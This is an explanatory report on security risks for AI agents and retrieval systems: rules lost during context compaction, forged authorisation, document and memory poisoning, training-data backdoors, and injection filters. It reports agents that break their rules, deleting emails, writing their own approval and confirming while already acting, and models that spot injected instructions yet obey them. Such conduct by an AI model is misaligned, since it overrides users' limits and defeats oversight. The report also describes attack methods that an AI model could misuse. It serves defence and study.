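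Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, which compaction typically reduced to a few hundred tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. Some of the histories were more than a hundred separate chats joined together, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first chat as no longer applying. Results were little better for real instructions from programming projects, where no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

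However, *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when their context was compacted frequently, and that in some open models a late token can cost seven times as much to generate as an early one. The accuracy result and the inbox experiment's finding can both be true, because a summary that preserves the goal and the progress so far is enough to finish a task, and the agents that deleted promotional emails were finishing theirs. A test of task accuracy doesn't detect a broken rule unless following the rule is part of the score.

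Summaries are also a poor way to keep exact lists. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether an item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact table made for such questions, did far better at the same size. Keeping its false positives to 1% takes about 9.6 bits per item, or 18 kilobytes for the whole list. The company's list of 10,000 contracts similarly belongs in a database, where the agent can look up each one.

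### Keeping rules out of the summary

Since the loss happens in the summary, Chen's method uses software to store each rule outside it and reinsert the rule word for word after every compaction. This cut violations to zero for all seven models and used about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

Chen then looked for ways to defeat it. A recent message that posed as the operator and cancelled the rule raised violations to 17%. Labelling the stored rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced this only to 10%, because the label, the rule and the forged message all reach the model as text. Chen also found that text in a document addressed to the summariser can make it drop a rule. A fixed attack of this kind led to violations in 28% of episodes on average, no worse than the 30% under ordinary compaction, but versions tailored to each of three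 models led to violations in 65% to 100% of episodes.

The software also has to recognise what counts as a rule. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy lasting instructions into a register, which the system adds after the summary. The register kept more than 90% of instructions overall, but only 88% of those that restrict actions, such as an order not to send emails, and losing these would do the most harm. Because the model reads only user messages, the register excludes instructions planted in documents, but it also misses rules in genuine policy files.

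An agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to the inbox agent just after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session it wrote its own statement of approval, and in another it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Chen's result of zero came from episodes that ended in a single decision, whereas the inbox agent had many chances to go wrong and received the reminder only once.

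If the company knows its rules in advance, it should put them in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which some frameworks don't compact. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules stored there, but it raised the violation rate by 33 to 50 percentage points for rules in user messages, memory or tool output. This doesn't help with an instruction that an employee gives halfway through a session.

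With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can now carry notes into a new context window when the old one fills up, and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. That should help it recover a test result or a price. It is less likely to help with a forgotten prohibition, because an agent that no longer has the rule in its context has little reason to search for it.

### Whose words decide what the agent may do?

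Some systems add a separate program, an authoriser, that reads the user's request and works out which actions it permits. If the user only asked about last month's spending, the authoriser blocks any payment, whatever the agent has read. These designs can be among the better defences against prompt injection, but they depend on the authoriser reading the user's own words.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that compaction can break the assumption that user messages come from the user. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. An authoriser that reads the latest user message then takes its permissions from a summary that a model wrote, partly from documents.

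In one experiment, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain information. After compaction reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), and in 59% when a newer model worked out the permissions. Permissions based on the user's messages never allowed it. An agent acting on the summary-based permissions made the payment in 33 of 80 runs.

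A better summariser would not fully solve this. Recent models labelled planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely labelled a plain account number. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any authoriser that sees only text and not who wrote it:

`chance of accepting a genuine record − chance of accepting a forged one ≤ D`

D is the total variation distance between the texts that genuine and forged records produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of text can't be told apart and 1 if they never overlap. If a forged notice has the same format and the same kind of account number as a real one, D is 0, and an authoriser that accepts 90% of real notices will accept 90% of forgeries.

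One remedy is to give the agent and the authoriser different texts. The agent reads the summary. The authoriser reads only the user's messages, which software marks with a cryptographic tag on arrival and carries forward unchanged. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the authoriser permits nothing. In 40 episodes with an attack, the attacker succeeded 7 times without this protection and never when the agent read the summary with the protection in place. With the protection, the agent completed 19 of the 40 legitimate tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. Most of this drop came from compaction itself, since the agent completed only 18 tasks when the researchers moved the summary without adding the protection.

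The researchers tested the method by replaying benchmark sessions and have not yet built it into a working product. They also changed Progent, the authoriser they tested, to set new permissions for each request instead of once per session. A summary cannot affect permissions that are set once per session, but with that setting the agent finished a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent set permissions for each request. The method cannot help when the user relies on the document for the account number, as in "pay whatever the notice says". It also treats text that the user pastes into a message as the user's own.

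### Approval outside the model

In the inbox experiment, the deletion tool ran as soon as the agent called it. If the mail program had held each deletion until the user pressed a button, losing the instruction would have led only to a list of proposed deletions, with no emails lost. This check doesn't depend on what the user said at the start of the session, so compaction can't affect it. The company could require the same approval before an agent makes payments, cancels contracts or messages outsiders. For emails, a trash folder that keeps them for a month would also allow recovery if someone approves the wrong deletions.

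Software can enforce a rule only if it can recognise when an action breaks it. It can easily block every deletion but would struggle to tell whether an email reveals one supplier's prices to another. Frequent approval requests also wear people down, and somebody who has to approve 460 deletions one at a time will soon stop reading them. A single list of the deletions, sorted by sender, is easier to check properly.

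The person approving also needs enough time and information to disagree. Human review was Lavingia's main safeguard, but VA employees told ProPublica that in a round of cuts before his program existed, some had only hours to defend a contract. One internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. A reviewer who sees only the verdict "administrative service" can't tell that the model read six of 15 pages, so the approval screen should show which pages the model received and which passage it based its verdict on.

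## How can a few planted documents corrupt a large collection?

An attacker doesn't have to outweigh a collection of 10,000 contracts to corrupt an answer, because retrieval gives the model only a few passages to read. When an employee asks what O'Neill Haulage charges per mile, the system picks ten of its 140,000 passages, and the model reads nothing else. A planted passage has to compete only with the few passages about O'Neill's rates. The rest of the archive gives no protection, however large it is.

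*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted text to succeed. The system must retrieve it for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Meeting only one condition achieves very little. The system always retrieved planted texts that only repeated the question, but it gave the false answer to 3% of questions. Texts optimised to force the false answer, without regard to retrieval, almost never reached the model and succeeded for 2% of questions.

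The paper's own attack met both conditions with short, fluent texts, although the attacker could neither see the collection nor query the system. For each of 100 questions with brief factual answers, the attacker planted five texts in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. That rate fell only to 95% in a collection of 21 million passages, about eight times as large.

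These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were PaLM 2, GPT-4 and others of that generation. The set-up also favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so about 96% of what the model read was false. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. The experiment is strong evidence that planted text is easy to get retrieved, but weaker evidence about what a model does with one false passage among several true ones.

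### Tests on newer systems

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed the attacker only one planted text per question and still reported more success than earlier attacks. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five attacks that each used a single document, and all five worked less well on leading models than on cheaper ones. Newer models were not always more resistant, however. The paper's own attack succeeded 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5.

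*DenialRAG* suggests that a strong model can reject a claim that contradicts what it learned in training, but has more trouble with a claim presented as newer information. If so, a private archive is more vulnerable than these tests imply, because no model learned O'Neill's rates in training and any rate in a contract could have changed recently.

A system's design, as well as its model, affects how vulnerable it is to planted documents. *Architecture Matters* (2026) tested several designs that all answered about 92% of questions correctly when the documents were clean. One attack succeeded about 82% of the time against plain RAG, 43.8% against an agent that could run further searches, and 24.4% against a recursive language model, which breaks up the text and calls itself on the pieces. Comparing the designs only on clean documents would not have revealed these differences.

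Ordinary features of modern search systems also hinder attackers. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that splitting documents into passages and reranking the results weakened many published attacks, which had been tested on simpler systems. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), one kind of attack got its documents retrieved in 38% of attempts when the system searched by embedding alone, and never when it also searched by keyword. But both papers then adapted their attacks to the better search, and in *Semantic Chameleon* the adapted versions succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. These features are therefore worth having, though an attacker who expects them can partly get around them.

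*Semantic Chameleon* also tested five models on 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to show a difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Llama 4 is probably more vulnerable than either.

Agents that research a question on the open web face the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone can add text to a forum or a review page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) added as few as 13 words to one frequently retrieved page. For a given topic, the agents retrieved the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. The attacker didn't need to know how the user would phrase the question. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research in which agents that cross-checked their sources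 often diluted the effect of a single planted page, though attacks succeeded significantly more often once the attacker could add an entry to the results of every search. The 13-word attack promoted products and restaurants, and such recommendations probably survive cross-checking better than factual claims do, because no other page contradicts them.

### When an agent remembers what it read

A planted passage in a document collection does harm only when somebody asks a question that retrieves it. But if an agent copies the passage into its memory, a single reading can affect many later sessions, even after the company has deleted the document.

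*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways outside content can get into an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey a text that tells it to remember something. It may judge a false claim useful and save it, following its operator's standing instruction to save useful information. Compaction may carry the claim into a summary that the system keeps. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker supplied.

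A planted claim does not have to look like a command. In one example, a document about an office network states that re-entering credentials at an outside address is standard procedure for staying connected. The agent saves this as network policy. Weeks later, it may tell an employee to type a password into the attacker's site.

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, on 3,240 cases. They first checked whether the false entry had reached the agent's memory. They then opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the entry affected the response. The success rate for the second check covers only entries that the agent had saved, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both stages.

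| Planted content | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and later used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: saved and later used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until compaction kept it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| False fact with no command | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
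| False record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 36% |

On average across attack types, about 5% of attempts worked on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its saved memory into the system message at the start of every session, which makes it better at long projects but also easier to poison. OpenClaw looks at its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

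Another model might give quite different rates. Many of the cases also delivered the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted data, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. However, the attacker in these tests could only write documents, web pages and messages. Many earlier studies assumed direct access to the agent or its memory, an assumption that *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls impractical. Attackers also have a commercial motive. A February 2026 Microsoft report, cited in *MemoryDojo* (2026), describes the manipulation of AI memory for profit as "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

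Prompt injection detectors help only in part. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 84% of attacks that contained telltale wording but only 42.5% of those that didn't. They recommend tighter rules about what an agent may save, a record of each entry's origin, and the ability to quarantine entries from untrusted sources. For the contracts, the company could let its agent save what employees tell it but not what the contracts state. The agent would lose little, since it can look up the contracts again.

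### The 250-document experiment

Training data is the largest such collection, and until recently its size seemed to protect it. Researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, to corrupt the model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger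 and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

The researchers implanted a very narrow behaviour. A model that produces gibberish after a rare phrase is a nuisance, but it doesn't leak data or state a chosen falsehood, and anybody who triggered the gibberish would notice. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, and they got similar results with two other behaviours. One was switching from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other was answering harmful requests that a model should refuse, which they added to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo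 through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). With the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuning result should worry the company if it ever trains a model on its own records, because including many honest records won't dilute the effect of a few bad ones.

Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. They didn't test whether any trigger planted in the original training data survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence inconclusive. As they note, their result refutes the argument that dilution protects large collections, at least for models up to 13 billion parameters, but doesn't demonstrate a working attack on a finished assistant.

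### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known effort to feed false content to AI systems in bulk. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach human readers. Critics call this tactic LLM grooming.

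NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based news network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The test used 15 false narratives that the network had promoted (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*).

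*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found little evidence of grooming. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Most of those references debunked the claims, according to the researchers' own account in Pulse-Z, and they clustered around topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers attribute the results to "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot finds no reliable source and sometimes uses an unreliable one.

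The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked about claims that the network was actively pushing, so its figure measures how chatbots handle those claims, not how often an ordinary user meets propaganda. A chatbot that repeats such a claim may not have got it from a Pravda site, since others may have published it too. The reply is a self-described small-scale analysis, and its 13 prompts are too few to rule out an effect on other subjects. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) put the failure rate on Pravda claims at 24%. That rate includes non-responses, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 33%.

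The two explanations also overlap. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and Ridl, a site that analyses Russian politics, argues that propaganda is especially good at filling them. NewsGuard (2025) itself noted in its June audit of breaking news that reliable information was often scarce or late. In *PoisonedRAG*'s terms, a void makes a false article easy to retrieve because it has nothing to outrank.

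The remedy depends on the cause. A developer who blames flooding will block the network's sites. But if missing sources are the main cause, blocking those sites leaves a gap that the next poor source can fill, so the chatbot also needs to be able to say it found nothing reliable. The company's archive has such gaps on almost every topic. For example, only O'Neill Haulage and the company have written about O'Neill's rates.

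### Checking a batch before it joins the collection

The company loads its contracts in batches of 500, so it can examine each batch as a whole before the system uses it. The simplest check is a schema, a list of the fields every record must have and the values each may take. A program can confirm that the end date is later than the start date and that the price is in a known currency. This catches a broken export very well, but it doesn't catch a false price that is plausible.

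The company should check for duplicates next. A program can compute a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and reject files whose codes match. Zou and colleagues tried this against their planted texts, and the attack's success rate didn't change because no two of the texts were identical. Searching for near-duplicates catches more, but it also catches contracts written from one template, so the company should group the matches for inspection instead of deleting them.

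The company can also compare each batch with earlier ones. If a supplier that normally sends five documents a month sends 80, or if the average contract has doubled in length, somebody should find out why. This check would detect a small version of the Pravda network. It would almost certainly miss one false contract among 500, because one contract hardly changes any average, just as 250 documents hardly change the averages across 260 billion tokens.

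Limits on sources are more powerful because they don't depend on spotting anything odd in the text. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded web domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. The company can go further because it knows who sent each contract, so it can require that any answer about O'Neill's rates come only from documents it signed with O'Neill. A rival supplier could then plant a hundred passages about O'Neill without affecting that answer. O'Neill could still misstate its own rates, but the company has a signed copy to check them against.

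All of this depends on knowing where each document came from. The company must record the sender from the account that uploaded the file, because anyone can type a supplier's name into a document. Even an accurate record doesn't make the contents true, and if someone steals an honest supplier's account, that supplier will appear as the source of whatever the thief uploads.

While the checks run, the company can quarantine new contracts in a separate index that the question-answering system doesn't search. It can then test the batch with trial queries. For example, it might keep 300 questions with known answers, ask them with and without the new batch, and review any answer that changes. At about 8 cents a question, both rounds would cost $48.

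An attacker will probably choose a question outside those 300. So the company could also rerun the searches from several thousand past questions, without asking the model to answer them, and list every new document that now appears in the top ten. That list will also include genuine amendments, which a person has to distinguish from planted documents. There is little evidence on how large the drawbacks of such measures are. *Securing RAG* (2025) matches the known risks of RAG to remedies and warns that some remedies may reduce accuracy, but doesn't assess by how much.

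### Can a filter recognise planted text?

Many researchers have instead built filters that examine each retrieved passage just before the model reads it, and several report nearly perfect detection. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt those results. The program that Zou and colleagues released starts every planted passage with the exact target question. At least 8 of 21 published evaluations of defences used planted text made this way, so a filter could score well by detecting the repeated question.

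Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the original planted passages and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that got past a filter called RAGuard rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. In a medical collection, padding the planted texts to the length of the genuine ones raised another filter's miss rate from zero to 82.7%. The researchers' own filter let through 97.7% of the planted documents when the attacker knew how it worked.

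Filters also discard legitimate text. In the same tests, one filter rejected 24% of legitimate passages, and another, which looks for contradictions, rejected 42%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report this rate for the filter as deployed. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence, and found that some defences stopped certain attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases. A company choosing a filter should therefore check how many good answers it spoils as well as how many attacks it stops.

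### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that limits how much any one passage can affect the final answer, without judging the passages. The model answers the question once from each passage, without seeing the others, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. A program then combines the answers, and for questions with a fixed set of possible answers it can count votes.

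Suppose nine of ten passages support a notice period of 30 days and one supports 60. An attacker who alters a passage can take a vote from 30 days and give it to 60, which narrows the lead by two. The leading answer is safe as long as:

`leader's votes − runner-up's votes > 2 × number of altered passages`

The vote here is 9 to 1, a lead of eight. Altering three passages can narrow it to 6 to 4, which leaves the result unchanged, while altering four can produce a 5 to 5 tie. Adding new passages that push old ones out of the top ten can do no more harm than altering the same number. The guarantee holds whatever the altered passages contain, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

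Most questions don't have a fixed set of answers, and a program can't easily tell that "Mount Everest" and "the highest is Everest" are votes for the same answer. For short answers, RobustRAG counts each keyword at most once per separate answer and drops those with low counts. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. For longer answers, RobustRAG combines the model's next-word predictions across the passages.

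On one set of questions about recent news, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for plain RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of questions whatever the planted passage contained, while plain RAG could guarantee none. The evaluation focused on small attacks, typically one planted passage in ten. The system cut the success rate of two actual attacks, one of them *PoisonedRAG*, from over 90% to about 10%. The models were small or old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but the arithmetic of the vote is the same for any model.

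Voting discards correct evidence when that evidence is in the minority. If nine older documents give O'Neill's original rate and one amendment gives the current rate, the vote returns the original rate. The keyword count would drop the new figure just as it drops a planted one, because it can't tell whether a rare figure is correct.

A different problem arises when a fact appears in only one of ten passages. RobustRAG ignores the nine that yield "I don't know", so the one remaining answer wins. A planted passage can win in the same way. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and say that no method that relies only on the passages can work unless the useful honest ones outnumber the planted ones. This condition is reasonable for public facts that many websites report, but it often fails in a contract archive, where most facts appear in only one document.

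Answering from each passage separately also fails when a question needs two passages, such as one stating a limit on liability and another stating its exception. The system can read passages in pairs, but ten passages then give only five votes, and one planted passage corrupts a whole pair. If all five pairs would otherwise agree, the attacker needs to corrupt three of them to change the result.

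The votes must come from independent sources too. With the default overlap, most clauses in a contract appear in two passages, so a false clause would get two votes. A supplier who sends five documents could get ten. The company should count one vote per supplier, and a system that searches the web should count the Pravda network's sites as one publisher.

For facts that change, the company would do better to rank documents by date than to count them. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on dates, because an attacker can forge the date on a web page. But the company has its own record of when it signed each amendment, so it can take O'Neill's rate from the latest amendment and show the employee the older documents that disagree.

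## Can malicious instructions be filtered out before the model reads them?

Dates and signatures help the company decide which of two rates is current, but they don't help with the earlier example of a contract that tells AI systems, in ordinary type on page 13, to approve the supplier's invoices. That contract can be genuine and pass every check on its format and text.

The company could run a separate classifier that looks for malicious instructions before the model receives the text. It could mark the supplier's text so that the model can distinguish it from the company's own instructions. Or it could choose a model whose developer has trained it not to obey instructions in documents. Microsoft and Google combine versions of all three.

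### Classifiers that flag suspect text

An input classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on examples of known injections and ordinary text. It scores each new text, and the system treats anything above a set threshold as suspect. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. Microsoft offers a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When Prompt Shields flags a text, the customer's application must block it or take another defensive action.

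The best argument for classifiers is that they work in front of any model without changing it, and that developers can update them as new attacks appear. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google updates the classifiers for its office software. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, paid outside researchers and public reports. It generates many variants of each attack, retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on the rest. If Google needs to block an attack before retraining, it can use a simple text pattern.

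Gavish gives no success rates. Training and testing also both use variants of the same known attacks, so a good score shows only that a classifier recognises such variants. That is useful, but it is little evidence that the classifier would catch a new kind of attack. Google's testers partly compensate for this by looking for new attacks, and Gavish writes that injection isn't a problem that you "solve" and move on from.

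### Marking the untrusted text

Microsoft developed a method called spotlighting, in which a program alters the untrusted text and the system message tells the model how to recognise it. The system message also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the altered text. Microsoft describes three versions:

| Version | What the program does | What the model might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a random marker before and after the text | `<<The supplier shall notify>>` |
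| Datamarking | Puts a special character between the words | `The^supplier^shall^notify` |
| Encoding | Converts the text to a standard code such as base64 | `VGhlIHN1cHBsaWVy` |

Spotlighting has an advantage over a classifier because it treats every contract the same way and doesn't need to recognise an attack. If a supplier can't predict the random marker, it can't forge the end of its own document. With datamarking, even a sentence in the middle of page 13 is marked as coming from the contract.

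Microsoft calls this protection probabilistic because it reduces the chance of a successful attack without ruling one out, and Ye and colleagues' finding about labels is another reason for caution. The marks can also cause problems: Base64 makes a text a third longer in characters, and a model that decodes it badly could get a price wrong. Microsoft says the versions differ in how easy they are to use, how well they protect and how much they interfere with the model's work.

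### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Structured queries combine marking with training. Within the prompt, a program uses reserved markers to separate the operator's request from the document, and it removes any imitations of those markers from the document. Developers then train the model on examples where the document contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. StruQ is the best-known system of this kind.

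An instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several ranks. The operator's system message usually outranks the user, and the user outranks documents and tool results. Syed and colleagues describe this as training a model to give more weight to text in trusted positions or with trusted markings.

This approach addresses the cause of the problem, the model's readiness to follow whatever text it receives. It also doesn't require the company to reject anything. An employee could ask what page 13 says and get an accurate answer, while the model leaves the invoices alone. Gavish reports that such training has made Gemini much better at ignoring injected instructions and no less efficient at routine work, though again he gives no figures.

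Malicious instructions are hard to filter out because users often want a model to follow the instructions in a document. If an employee asks an agent to complete the steps in a supplier's onboarding guide, the guide's instructions are part of the task. An instruction hierarchy, which ranks the employee's instructions above the document's, helps when the two conflict, but it helps less when a harmful step looks like part of the task.

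### How common are injected instructions?

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web for prompt injections. Their main source was about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches by hand, partly in groups. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, and on only 285 hosts.

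More than half of the matches were false alarms, often from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. When Google scanned Common Crawl for its own study, educational text also accounted for most false detections. The company would have the same problem if one of its suppliers sold security testing, since that supplier's contract might describe the attacks the filter looks for.

Khodayari and colleagues added more injections from two internet scanning services, for a total of 15,387, to study their aims. Some had several aims, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

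| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, person or website | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these people were trying to keep AI systems away from their own sites, and very few were trying to steal anything. Google's scan gave similar results. SecurityWeek reports that it found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine manipulation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that Google's source covers two to three billion pages a month but the study left out social media. Malicious injections may be becoming more common,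 since Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google finding of 32% more in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Most of the injections were also crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% simply told the model to drop its task and do something else. But the researchers found the injections by searching for known phrases, a method that would miss a politely worded request, a text in another language, or an instruction inside an image. They therefore call their count a lower bound, and we can't conclude from this sample that real injections are easy for classifiers to detect.

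The team also asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages. The models followed the injection in about 1.6% of the 5,200 trials. Small models did so in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, because the conversion had removed the signs that the instruction was hidden. Most RAG systems also work from plain text. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

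These rates don't apply directly to contracts. A collection of 10,000 files would most likely contain no injections at the web's rate, but about seven at the rate at which commands appeared in the CVs described earlier.

### Screening 10,000 contracts

Suppose instead that 20 of the company's 10,000 contracts contain instructions for the AI system. The company's classifier catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

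| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious contracts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean contracts | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| All contracts | about 118 | about 9,882 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged contracts are malicious, even though the classifier is right about 99% of clean contracts, because clean contracts far outnumber malicious ones. The filter is still useful because someone can check the 118 flagged contracts, or about 1,770 pages, while nobody was going to read all 150,000 pages. If only seven contracts were malicious, the filter would catch about six and still flag about 100 clean ones. A reviewer who finds one attack in every 17 flagged contracts may start to skim.

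The missed contracts are a bigger concern. If the classifier's misses are independent of each other, the chance that at least one malicious contract gets through is:

`1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88`

Although the filter catches 90% of malicious files, it still has an 88% chance of letting in at least one. To lower that chance to 5%, it would have to catch about 99.75% of them.

But misses usually aren't independent. If all 20 contracts came from one attacker who used the same wording, the classifier would probably catch all of them or none. The chance that any got through would then be only 10%, but if one did, all 20 would. False alarms can cluster too. If the filter flags a standard clause in the company's own template, it will flag every contract with that clause.

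### Long documents and short pieces

A classifier's advertised detection rate usually comes from short texts. *LongGuard* tested 15 configurations of 13 safety models and found that detection falls steeply as texts get longer. It placed short harmful passages in neutral encyclopaedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the models caught 73% of the harmful passages at 256 words, 44% at 4,096 words (a little less than one of the company's contracts) and 23% at 32,768 words. The average false alarm rate hardly changed, so it would not alert an operator to the drop in detection.

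One model fell from 86% to almost zero, while another fell only from 84% to 69%. These models detect harmful content, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than prompt injections. An injection classifier may behave differently, but it also has to find a small amount of suspect text in a large amount of ordinary text.

The researchers also tested long inputs filled with repeated copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 51 points when the rest of the text was harmless. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, meaning that the harmful passage was a smaller share of the input, rather than from length. In the six models whose internal workings the researchers examined, the passage received less of the attention that determines the final verdict.

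One remedy is to screen a document in short pieces. *LongGuard* divided texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. This raised the six models' average score from 65 to 82 out of 100, on a measure that counts both missed passages and false alarms. Two models already good at long texts gained very little. The company has already divided each contract into 14 passages of roughly 600 words for retrieval, so it could screen those.

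But 14 passages give the classifier 14 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean passages, independently of each other, it will flag about 13% of clean contracts, or 1,310 of them. To keep false alarms to about 100 contracts, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one clean passage in a thousand. A false-alarm rate is therefore meaningless unless the vendor also says how long the texts were.

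Splitting a document into pieces can also cut an instruction in two, so that neither half looks suspicious. *LongGuard* uses pieces that don't overlap and doesn't test this case. Each of the company's passages repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before, so any instruction of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one passage. This overlap handles accidental cuts, but it doesn't help if the document's author deliberately places the parts far apart, and even ordinary contracts define a term on page 2 and use it on page 13.

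The company could screen the whole contract as well as its passages, but dilution weakens that check. It could also screen the ten passages retrieved for each question together, just before the model reads them, which would bring together parts from two different contracts. But ten passages come to about 6,000 words, which is also long enough for dilution to matter.

### What happens when attackers adapt

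Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, using a method for each that could improve its attacks by learning from the results. Some methods were automatic, and the team also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the original reported tests of most of these defences, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

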